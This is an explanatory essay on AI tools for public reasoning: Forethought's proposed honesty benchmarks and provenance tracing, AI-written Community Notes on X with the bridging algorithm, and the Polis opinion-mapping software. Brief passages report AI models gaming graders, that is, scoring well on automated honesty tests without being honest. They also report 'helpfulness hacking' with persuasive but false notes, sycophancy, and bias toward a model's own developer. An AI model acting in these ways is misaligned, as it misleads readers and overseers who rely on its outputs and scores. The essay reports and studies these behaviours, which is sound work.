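If AI is going to write notes and rate politicians, people need a way to check it. Forethought's fourth proposal is a public set of tests for "epistemic virtue", with rankings that journalists could understand. In one method, the flip test, a tester could ask a model to judge a complaint about its developer, then the same complaint with a rival company's name. If the model consistently judges its developer more leniently, it is biased. Changing the user's opinion instead of the company's name would reveal sycophancy.

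Other tests would measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. They would also measure whether a model makes definite claims or avoids them by hedging. A "pedantic mode" test would extract every claim that a careful reader could attribute to an answer, including implied ones, and check each against sources.

Forethought hopes the rankings would influence developers, who tend to improve what they can measure, though it doesn't expect most people to look them up. Developers could raise their scores without improving the behaviour being tested, so Forethought recommends changing the tests from time to time. Recent models make this a practical concern. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ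 from what the user intended. A model with that skill could do well on an automated honesty test without being especially honest.

The last and most ambitious sketch is provenance tracing. A reader who clicked on a statistic in a news article would see where the newspaper found it, which study that source relied on, and what data the study used. The tool would break documents into individual claims, follow their citations and infer missing links. It would score each step and check for circular citation, in which several sources appear to confirm a claim but only repeat one another. An AI answer with no sources would count as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to make their models cite sources.

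Errors build up along such a chain. If a program identifies each link correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets all of a ten-link chain right is only 60%:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

Forethought acknowledges this problem, and adds that covering everything would be expensive. Getting started is also hard, because a map of sources is most useful when nearly complete. Forethought suggests building parts that are useful alone, such as a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the claim. The button seems the best first project in the sketches, because a user can open the paper and see whether the tool was right.

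### When honesty pays

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing people's incentives when they speak in public, and less from helping individual readers. It contrasts a society where people expect honesty and investigate suspected lies with one where lying is unremarkable. Each state tends to sustain itself, so a tool that moved a society from the second to the first could have a lasting effect.

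A simple example shows how a modest improvement might do this. Suppose a politician gains 10 points of support from a lie and loses 40 if somebody exposes it. On average, the lie helps the politician as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. If better tools raise that chance from 20% to 30%, the expected loss rises from 8 points to 12, and the politician is better off being honest. As lies become rarer, investigators can spend more time on each one, which raises the chance of exposure further.

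But the tool changes only the chance of exposure. If voters assume that all politicians lie, an exposed liar might lose 5 points instead of 40, and would still come out ahead even if exposure were certain. False accusations also weaken the incentive to be honest. If the tool wrongly flags 10% of honest statements, and each flag loses the politician 40 points, an honest politician expects to lose 4 points. The liar gains 10 and expects to lose 12, a net loss of only 2, so lying is again the better policy. The incentive therefore depends on how much more often the tool flags lies than honest statements, which is close to the idea of discernment.

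### From sketches to prototypes

In 2025, several months before the sketches appeared, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* invited researchers and programmers to build tools of this kind. It planned to pay each fellow $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks, from mid-July to early October, and offered a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fellows were to draw up plans, build prototypes and present them to possible funders at the end. The foundation hoped some would start new organisations afterwards.

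In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a respondent involved in the fellowship wrote that several projects from the 2025 group were continuing after the programme ended, several of them with the foundation's support. Another fellowship was possible but uncertain. When a reader asked for an example of a tool for exploring future scenarios, someone recommended Deep Future.

This is modest evidence that the field can absorb many more people, since it suggests that a few months of work can produce something a funder wants to keep supporting. But a tool that changes public incentives needs users who have no connection with the funder, and continued support is not evidence that it has them.

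### Who would build the tools anyway, and who would use them

Markets may supply some of these tools without charitable funding. Forethought advises developers to start with customers who have an urgent need, such as finance companies that trade on what other firms announce and would pay to know which firms keep their promises. That is good advice for a start-up, but ordinary investors can see the opportunity too, so charitable money makes more difference where nobody will pay, as with a free public record of politicians' accuracy. Such projects will probably also have the most trouble finding users.

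Speeding up these tools could also bring the dangers forward. In the earlier example, extra work brought an outbreak detector forward by four months, which put it ahead of the pathogen. If that work also made AI in general more capable and brought the pathogen forward by four months, the detector would still arrive three months after the pathogen. The risk differs between the four methods. A clearer interface for a fact-checking tool would do little to help anyone design a virus, but data that teach a model to reason better about research might improve its work on many other subjects.

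Another problem is that powerful people may adopt the tools first. In a later essay, *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*, Forethought expects unequal access to the best AI systems and warns that this favours abuse. Elites might keep excellent information for themselves while everyone else's understanding is badly distorted. Or the elites' own AI systems might learn from a public record polluted with falsehoods, so that even the people spreading them lose track of the truth. Forethought doesn't know which is more likely.

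The computing-power method makes this problem worse. It depends on persuading the leaders of AI companies and governments to favour certain applications, and they will naturally prefer a tool that improves their own decisions to one that exposes their broken promises. Buterin thought it might be enough for politicians and civil servants to have good tools in a crisis, but that would be no use for reliability tracking, which is meant to let outsiders judge them.

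Finally, people may not care enough about accuracy. A commenter on Forethought's essay argued that motivating people may be most of the task. The commenter said that people who feel threatened often use beliefs to show loyalty to a group, and that they have even less reason to look for the truth when it is hard to find. A reader of the newsletter worried that half of the public would see even a perfectly fair model as left-wing and the other half would see it as right-wing, and proposed building a separate model with fully public training data.

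Forethought answers that most people needn't choose the tools themselves to benefit from them. Hardly anyone looks at weather satellite data, but millions use forecasts based on it. Similarly, journalists could use provenance tracing, or a social network could add notes to everyone's feed. This might work for journalists, whose reputations depend partly on accuracy. A social network that earns money from attention has less incentive to add notes, because correcting an exciting falsehood may make people less interested in it.

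### Whether AI is improving at the right things

All five sketches assume that AI can judge evidence well or soon will be able to. But AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. A developer can have a model attempt a million programming problems, run the code, and reward the attempts that work. Developers have no such check for whether an argument is misleading or a research plan is promising. If this is why progress is uneven, models may keep getting better at mathematics while remaining unreliable on the questions people most need help with.

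*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, a kind of judgement that is hard to check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart, all scores in which the researchers had reported strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the higher-scored proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

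Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the best on general tests of how well AI carries out tasks on its own. Any single score is weak evidence, because a model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. The pattern across models is more informative, since strong performance on other tests did not carry over to this one.

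The comparison between models and people in *TASTE* was not entirely fair. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not. Someone replying for the project agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Before discussion, the researchers' agreement was only 53%, barely above chance. TASTE also measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research would have succeeded, so a model with unusual but correct opinions would get a low score.

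Evidence from other fields suggests that "judgement" covers several abilities that don't improve together. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also cite an analysis in which AI's "experimental research taste" has overtaken a human expert baseline.

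*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a different weakness. It gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models could find the general directions researchers pursued, but rarely their concrete approaches. That might only show that the models were original, so experts also reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. Those whose ideas no human paper shared did worst. This pattern is worrying for tools meant to help people tell good arguments from attractive ones.

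The objection applies to some of the five sketches more than others. Finding a cited passage and comparing it with a claim is fairly easy to check, so citation checkers can improve as models do. Deciding whether an accurate paragraph leaves a false impression, or whether a politician broke a vague promise, takes judgement, and it is uncertain how much models will improve at that. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) similarly recommends that in safety research, AI should take tasks with an easily verified numerical result and people should decide what is worth measuring.

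It also gives Forethought's argument some support. If AI lags in judgement because good data are scarce, and companies concentrate on subjects where data are easy to get, then deliberate work on data could make an unusually large difference. TASTE is an example of such work. Agreement rose from 53% to 68% after the researchers discussed their scores and the team kept only the confident ones, a method others can copy. Critics replied that a benchmark for research judgement would help companies speed up AI research in general. The project's defenders answered that skill at one such test probably doesn't transfer easily to others, although they granted that it might in future. The better such training transfers, the more it would help epistemic tools, but the more it would also speed up everything else.

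### Loops that reward a good start

Despite these doubts, Forethought argues for acting early because good and bad reasoning both tend to reinforce themselves. In the good case, people with reliable information can recognise which tools are reliable and improve them further, and Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples. In the bad case, people lose the ability to notice that anything is wrong, as when a cult tells its members to cut contact with sceptical relatives.

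AI adds feedback loops of its own. Models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, so one generation's errors can pass to the next. Early products also shape what customers expect. People who get used to flattering assistants may find an honest one unpleasant, which would give companies less reason to sell one.

In the past, such loops have tended to weaken. Spreading propaganda took many willing helpers, and the more a regime distorted the truth, the more opposition it provoked. People also learned to distrust new kinds of deception. Forethought fears that AI will replace the helpers and change the information environment faster than people can adapt. There would still be limits to how far people could be misled, because they are not infinitely suggestible and events sometimes contradict what they have been told. Forethought thinks it "decently likely" that society's reasoning will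 become much better or much worse than it has ever been.

The case for extreme outcomes is weakest in assuming that adaptation will stay slow. If AI makes propaganda easier to produce, it also makes checking easier, because the people who check can automate their work too. Forethought recognises that some tools may favour the defender. In one example, politicians respond to rhetoric highlighting by using subtler language, but the public still gains because provenance is hard to fake. Whether correction keeps up will depend on the tool and on who has access to it, so the case is plausible but far from settled.

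These loops also mean that releasing a tool a few months earlier could do harm. Forethought warns that an early but flawed tool may be hard to replace because people already trust it. For example, if a reliability tracker reached millions of users while AI still judged vague promises badly, it could become the accepted authority and keep better trackers from catching on.

In his 2024 essay *What's important in "AI for epistemics"?*, Lukas Finnveden distinguished work that makes AI systems better at finding things out, relative to their other abilities, from work that helps people trust AI's findings to the right degree. A tool that is right nine times in ten does damage if its users always believe it, and is wasted if they ignore it. Forethought favours building the tools into platforms that people already use. This solves the problem of reaching a mass audience, but it also means that most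 users will never have compared the tool with another one and will have little idea how often it is wrong.

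## Community Notes on X and its AI writers

Forethought's plan for notes on every web page would extend Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) started in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Only people could write the notes until September 2025, when X began to allow AI programs to write them too. By June 2026, X's own program was writing about half of the notes that the public saw. Volunteers still decide which notes appear, so Community Notes is a large-scale test of whether people can stay in control of a tool when AI does much of the work.

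### From draft to display

A volunteer who finds a post misleading writes a note, usually with a link to a source. At first only other contributors see it. They rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and they can add tags to explain why. About once an hour, an algorithm recalculates the notes' scores. Notes with high scores appear publicly under the post, and those with very low scores are marked "not helpful". Notes in between have the status "needs more ratings". A note's status locks after two weeks.

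Birdwatch originally counted votes and chose notes that 84% of raters found helpful, a rule that an organised group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described its replacement, which uses bridging. This means ranking content by whether people who usually disagree both approve of it, instead of by total approval. The algorithm predicts each rating from four parts:

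predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and leniency reflects how generous one particular rater is. The algorithm finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, without any data on which side anyone is on, and raters who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. On X, these viewpoints match political leanings fairly closely. If a rater and a note lean the same way, the last part of the formula is positive and accounts for some of the rater's approval, so less of that approval counts towards the note's helpfulness.

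*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) lists the main conditions for displaying a note. Its helpfulness score must be at least 0.40, and its viewpoint score must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 so that it doesn't lean too far to either side.

Suppose the overall mean and the rater's leniency add up to a baseline of 0.2 for everyone. Raters on one side have a viewpoint of 1, and raters on the other have a viewpoint of −1. If the first side rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, the numbers that fit are a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5:

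0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × 0.5) = 1

0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

A helpfulness of 0.3 is below the threshold, so the note stays hidden. If each side gives another note an average rating of 0.9, there is no difference to attribute to viewpoint. That note's helpfulness is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so it appears.

In this simple version, the size of each side doesn't affect a note's helpfulness. If 90 people on the first side and 10 on the second rate the divisive note, 90% of raters approve of it. It would have passed the old 84% rule, but its helpfulness is still 0.3.

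### Why notes with few ratings score low

The example leaves out regularisation, a penalty on large numbers that stops the algorithm from reading too much into a few ratings. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, because Wojcik and colleagues thought it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one. Laprevotte calculates that it works roughly like adding nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note:

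score = helpfulness without the penalty × ratings / (ratings + 9)

The popular note in the example would score 0.25 after five ratings and 0.37 after ten. It would not reach 0.40 until its twelfth rating, even if everyone who saw it liked it equally well.

The rule makes it harder for a few friends to get a note shown, but it also hides many notes that raters like. Laprevotte recalculated the scores of 529,847 notes that had failed only on helpfulness. About a third of them would have passed if they had received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Among those that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day.

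Laprevotte proposes publishing notes by precedent instead. A new note would appear if the evidence from its raters was at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes X had already published. The measures include support and opposition on each side. When Laprevotte replayed 857,256 notes from X's records, the rule selected 75% of the notes X had published and 35,945 others. Raters liked these extra notes about as much as the ones that only X's rule had chosen.

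### What notes written by people achieved

Much of the evidence on the accuracy of notes concerns health. Allen and colleagues examined notes about Covid-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system. Good sources on vaccines are easy to find, so the result may not carry over to breaking news or political arguments.

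Notes also change what people believe. In an April 2022 survey, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading posts with or without a note. Those who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier wave, notes chosen by the bridging algorithm reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old voting rule.

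Contributors had annotated every post in these surveys as potentially misleading, so the results can't show whether notes improve discernment. A test of that would also need critical notes on accurate posts.

Studies appear to disagree on whether notes reduce the spread of misleading posts. Miller and colleagues cite two that found a reduction. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and doubled the odds that their authors would delete them. But *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no such benefit when it compared engagement before and after the feature expanded. Engagement fell in parallel for misleading and accurate posts.

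Delay could explain much of the difference. Laprevotte reports that notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, and cites research in which about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by the time its note became visible. If a note then cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, it prevents only 9% of the total:

0.20 × 0.46 = 0.092

A note can therefore greatly affect the posts that carry it while having little effect on the platform as a whole. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) also cites a study in which people gained followers and likes after one of their posts received a note. Professional fact-checkers are even slower than Community Notes. During the 2022 American elections, their median article came out four days after a false story first appeared.

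Most proposed notes never appear. Laprevotte puts the share that X shows at 9%, and cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display any. Some of the hidden notes are bad, and others lack ratings or approval from both sides. Soham De and colleagues tried to keep the useful parts with Supernotes. An AI system writes each Supernote by combining several proposed notes into one that more people are likely to accept. They tested Supernotes on recruited participants rather than on X.

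Organised groups can also get a visible note hidden. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin injections. The note earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the post then asked more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to vote the note down, and within about a day the note had gone back to "needs more ratings". The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

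### How X admits AI writers

AI can write notes faster than volunteers, but more notes are of little use if nobody rates them. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), a group of academics and X employees, proposed that both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. They argued that public trust depends on who rates the notes, so people could still trust notes drafted by AI. They also warned that AI might produce more notes than volunteers could handle.

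X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone can apply, but a new AI writer must pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have links that open, and at least 98% must be free of harassment and abuse according to a classifier. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a model trained on past ratings to predict whether contributors will find a note helpful. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that became public, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

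None of these checks establishes that a note is true. A working link may not support the claim, and ClaimOpinion predicts approval rather than accuracy. The test also isn't very selective. Miller and colleagues report that 65 accounts started the test and 32 went on to publish notes. Of the other 33, only five failed the ClaimOpinion check, and the rest either submitted too few notes or never used the access they had earned.

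The quota that follows is stricter. X takes the number of a program's notes that became "helpful", subtracts the number that became "not helpful", and divides by the total. If 12 of 100 notes became helpful and 2 became not helpful, this hit rate is 10%:

(12 − 2) / 100 = 0.10

A program's hit rate is the percentage of its notes rated helpful minus the percentage rated not helpful. A program with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. X excludes some notes with very few ratings from the calculation, so that programs aren't penalised for writing about obscure posts. By a similar calculation, human writers average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. A program with that record could submit only about five notes a day.

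AI writers also have to choose from lists of posts that users have questioned, for example by requesting a note or by asking the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day and the longest about 24,000. An AI writer has to build up a good record before it can use the longer lists.

Human contributors rate AI-written notes, which are labelled as such, under the same rules as other notes. The developer Nathan Young described an early AI note writer in *World's First AI Community Note*. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, quotes him as admitting that the first version produced "far too many mediocre/bad notes". The tool improved after he added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric.

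### Better ratings, fewer notes on display

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and then GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The program skipped about 29% of the posts it received because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and about another 7% because there was too little evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The AI and human notes together received 108,169 ratings.

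Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among people with stronger views, especially on the right. Li and Bakker's published coefficients imply an advantage of about 0.10 for a rater with a viewpoint of −0.5, well to the left, but only about 0.01 for one at 0.5, equally far to the right.

X nevertheless showed 18.02% of the human notes and only 13.07% of the AI notes. The main reason seems to be that AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, whereas people could write at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes are visible for longer and collect more ratings. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, and AI notes 22.

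Laprevotte's version of the penalty shows how much this matters. To score 0.40 with 51 ratings, a note needs a helpfulness of 0.47 before the penalty. With 22 ratings, it needs 0.56:

0.40 × (51 + 9) / 51 = 0.47

0.40 × (22 + 9) / 22 = 0.56

For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on the same post. The AI notes scored slightly higher, averaging 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference in how many notes of each kind would have appeared on X was not. In another comparison, people who had rated an AI note and a human note on the same post rated them equally 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases.

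The tags help explain why. Raters more often praised the AI notes for good sources and neutral language, and less often called them argumentative. But among people who gave a poor or middling rating, 37% said the AI note wasn't needed, compared with 26% for human notes. The program sometimes took jokes and opinions literally and corrected them. R Street found the same weakness in other AI writers. One note correctly said that a public figure had attended a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

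### How AI came to write half of the visible notes

The R Street Institute studied 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI programs wrote 7.4% of them but 13.9% of those that X showed. X showed 18.0% of the AI-written notes and 8.9% of the human-written ones, which seems to contradict Li and Bakker's result.

The difference comes mostly from the human notes in each sample. R Street counted every human note on X, including many on posts that few people saw. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that their program had also chosen, and X showed 18.02% of those, about twice the general rate for human notes. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, so people are more likely to rate their notes. Much of the AI writers' apparent advantage in R Street's figures may therefore come from the choice of posts.

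Estimates of how many visible notes AI writes also differ, partly because the number of AI notes grew quickly. R Street counted 93 in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. The news outlet Indicator later reported that eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes.

| Source | Period | Whose notes | Share of visible notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% |
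| Indicator | First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% |
| Miller and colleagues | 2 to 29 June 2026 | X's own AI writer | 52% |

X's own program, the Community Writer, runs several accounts, so it is probably responsible for a good part of Indicator's figure too. One model picks posts likely to earn a public note. Two versions of Grok, one of them trained specifically on Community Notes data, then research the posts and write drafts, and other models reject drafts that seem unnecessary or poorly sourced. After submission, the program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes with poor ratings, sometimes after only three.

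This design saves volunteers' time. In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of visible ones, but used only 22% of the ratings. It also reduced the delay that had held back Li and Bakker's writer. The median post on the longest list was about three hours old when it arrived, compared with ten hours on the shortest. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time. But deleting notes quickly gives the first few raters more power, which could help a group that organises to suppress a note.

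Miller and colleagues report that X showed 86% more helpful notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer joined, and that AI writers contributed to the increase. The comparison can't show how much of the increase they caused, because in late 2025 X also introduced a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, which would probably have raised the total anyway.

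AI writers often cover posts that people don't, which is better evidence that they add something. Among posts with a visible note in June 2026, 42% had notes only from AI, 30% had notes only from people, and 28% had proposals from both. R Street also found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month as AI output grew, so AI writers weren't driving them away, at least until March.

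Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some posts, but the percentage would be the same if no volunteer would have written a note anyway, or if someone who disliked the AI note didn't think it was worth writing a competing one.

### Whether a helpful note is a true one

The bridging formula favours notes that people with different politics approve of, without checking whether the notes are true. Those people can share a mistake, so a false note can win their approval. The formula can also hide an accurate note for as long as one side rejects it. R Street found that X showed only 5.7% of human-written notes on political subjects, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes overall.

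Approval from both sides is some evidence that a note is accurate, because partisans have an incentive to look for errors in notes that hurt their own side. A note approved by both groups has therefore faced more scrutiny than one approved by a single group. The vaccine study supports this link for one subject, but it covered notes from before the AI writers arrived, and the new evidence consists largely of ratings. Miller and colleagues measured how often their program's notes appeared, how many people saw them and how many ratings they used, but did not ask experts to check whether the notes were right.

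Li and Bakker compared the reputations of the websites that notes cited and found that the AI writer's sources were somewhat better, though a reputable source can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. When raters disliked a note, they marked it as incorrect about equally often whether AI (24%) or a person (23%) had written it. The AI writer's higher ratings therefore came with better sources and a calmer tone, but there was no sign that raters found fewer errors in its notes.

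This matters more once developers train AI on the ratings. Li and colleagues call their version of this training reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft, then calculate the draft's likely helpfulness score. Developers would train the AI writer with that score as the reward, so that it learned to write notes people on both sides would approve of.

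An AI writer trained this way might become more accurate, because raters look for accuracy, among other things. But Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which AI writes polished notes that persuade raters without being true, and may even assemble convincing evidence for a false claim. They also worry that the AI would settle on a bland style that offends nobody. Their suggestions include rewarding new approaches and having two AI systems argue for and against a note, so that raters can see its weak points.

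An imaginary example shows how the number of good notes and the number of errors could rise together. Suppose a program proposes 90 true notes and 10 false ones, and raters approve 10% of the true notes and 2% of the false ones. On average, 9 true notes and 0.2 false ones appear, so about 2% of visible notes are false. If training raises the approval rates to 20% and 10%, 18 true notes and 1 false one appear. Readers get twice as many true notes, but the share of false ones has risen to about 5%:

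1 / (18 + 1) = 0.05

Ratings alone could not reveal this change, because the false notes are the ones that fooled the raters. Someone would have to check a sample of visible notes independently, as Allen and colleagues did with notes about vaccines.

X already uses past ratings at several stages. It trained one of the Community Writer's two Groks on what contributors had found helpful. ClaimOpinion, also trained on ratings, picks the best draft, and another model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. For posts with pictures or video, a separate check tests the evidence more directly by comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. For example, if a note claims that someone took a picture out of context, the source has to contain that exact picture.

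### Who decides what readers see

Indicator argues that Community Notes, which was meant to draw on ordinary users, now depends on a few bots and the people who run them. Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number on display. Miller and colleagues, who include Coleman, add that AI writers change only how notes get written and that users still control which ones appear.

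By the standards Buterin sets for information defence, this is a strong reply. No single model decides which notes appear. The scoring algorithm and the ratings are public, and X has released the Community Writer's software under an open-source licence. The program is subject to the same test and quotas as its competitors and has no private access to X's systems. Raters also use their power over which notes appear. Only about a tenth of the posts on which the Community Writer submitted a note showed one from it, although many of the other notes lacked ratings.

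But raters can choose only among the notes that somebody proposes. If Grok tended to overlook one kind of falsehood or misunderstood a subject, that weakness could affect half of the visible notes. Readers might not notice, because a false post without a note looks the same as a post that needs no correction. Human writers are the main protection against this, and competing AI writers could be another.

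The same rules apply to every program, but the competition isn't quite equal. To use the longest and fastest list, a program must have earned at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones in the previous 90 days. New programs therefore receive posts hours later, and late notes attract fewer ratings. X also writes the entry test and the quota formula, trains the model that predicts approval, and can change all of them. So although the judging of notes is decentralised, their supply is rather centralised, and the judges' independence matters more as that supply becomes more concentrated.

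In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes to give people a larger part in the writing. Grok writes a draft, contributors suggest changes and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when contributors challenged the draft's main claim. But Grok still decided which suggestions to accept. AI writers do worst at judging whether a post deserves a note, and Grok adopted opinions on that question much less readily than factual corrections.

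Collaborative notes appeared less often than notes by people or AI alone, again apparently mainly because they received too few ratings. De and colleagues still regard them as a useful addition because they mostly covered posts that had no other notes.

Other platforms have adopted the idea. TikTok calls its version Footnotes, and YouTube has tested notes on videos. Meta ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and introduced notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta says on its *Community Notes* page that it judges whether people have different views partly by how they rate things, much as X does. Notes may be a poor substitute for professional fact-checking, though, because they often rely on it. Research that Miller and colleagues cite found that notes about falsehoods already on record were twice as likely as other notes to cite fact-checkers.

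According to Laprevotte, Meta's system published only 6% of proposed notes and was too slow and too easy to manipulate for Meta to extend it to more countries. Meta started from X's published algorithm but keeps its own version closed. X releases its notes and ratings, which allowed Laprevotte, R Street, and Li and Bakker to examine its system, but outsiders have no comparable way to learn how Meta's choices work.

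## Polis and the mapping of opinion in large groups

Polis uses a kind of bridging similar to that of Community Notes, but its participants consider what a community should do rather than whether a correction is helpful. Its developers began work on the software in 2012, and governments, political movements and companies have since used it to consult groups of a few dozen to more than 30,000 people.

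An organiser posts a question with some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone. In MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, said that removing replies takes away much of the reason for trolling.

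### From a table of votes to a map

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how the software works. It stores votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes.

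The software then turns the table into a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, a standard statistical method. The horizontal axis is the combination of statements on which people's votes differ most, and the vertical axis captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. People who vote alike appear close together. Finally, the software tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number that best separates people who vote differently.

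In a Taiwanese conversation about the ride-hailing company Uber, the map's horizontal axis captured 22% of the variation in votes and its vertical axis 6.2%, so the map left out more than two-thirds. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, also objects that filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them, and that Polis can place people in groups whose centres are far from their views.

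### A score that one group can veto

The software uses the groups to find statements with support on every side. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

agreement rate = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate, so a statement with no votes starts at one half. The score is the product of all the groups' agreement rates.

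Imagine a town with 80 drivers and 20 cyclists, who form two groups and all vote on two proposals.

| Proposal | Drivers who agree | Cyclists who agree | Share of all votes | Score without smoothing | Score with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a car park | 80 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 82% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Repair the main road | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The car park wins an ordinary vote, but the road repair has a much higher score because most people in both groups want it.

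The result depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. Suppose it had put 40 of the drivers in one group and the other 40 with the cyclists. All 40 people in the first group would support the car park, and so would 42 of the 60 in the mixed group. Without smoothing, its score would be:

1.00 × 0.70 = 0.70

The road repair would still score 0.56 if its support among drivers were evenly spread, so the car park would now come first, even though nobody had changed their vote.

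### How much the software and the organiser decide

The groups are less distinct than they look on the map. Polis sorts voters into two to five groups, so it divides even people who largely agree. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. Polis reported exactly two groups in about three-quarters of them.

Each calculation also starts from the result of the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the final groups. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the result matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. The new numbers weren't necessarily better, but an organiser who announces that the public "falls into two camps" may be reporting a quirk of the software.

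The software also decides which statements people are likely to see. Its formula favours new statements, statements that separate the groups, and statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has a smoothed agreement rate of 11/12, and one that everyone rejected has a rate of 1/12. The formula squares the difference, so if the two are otherwise equal, the popular statement is 121 times as likely to come up next:

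(11/12 ÷ 1/12)² = 121

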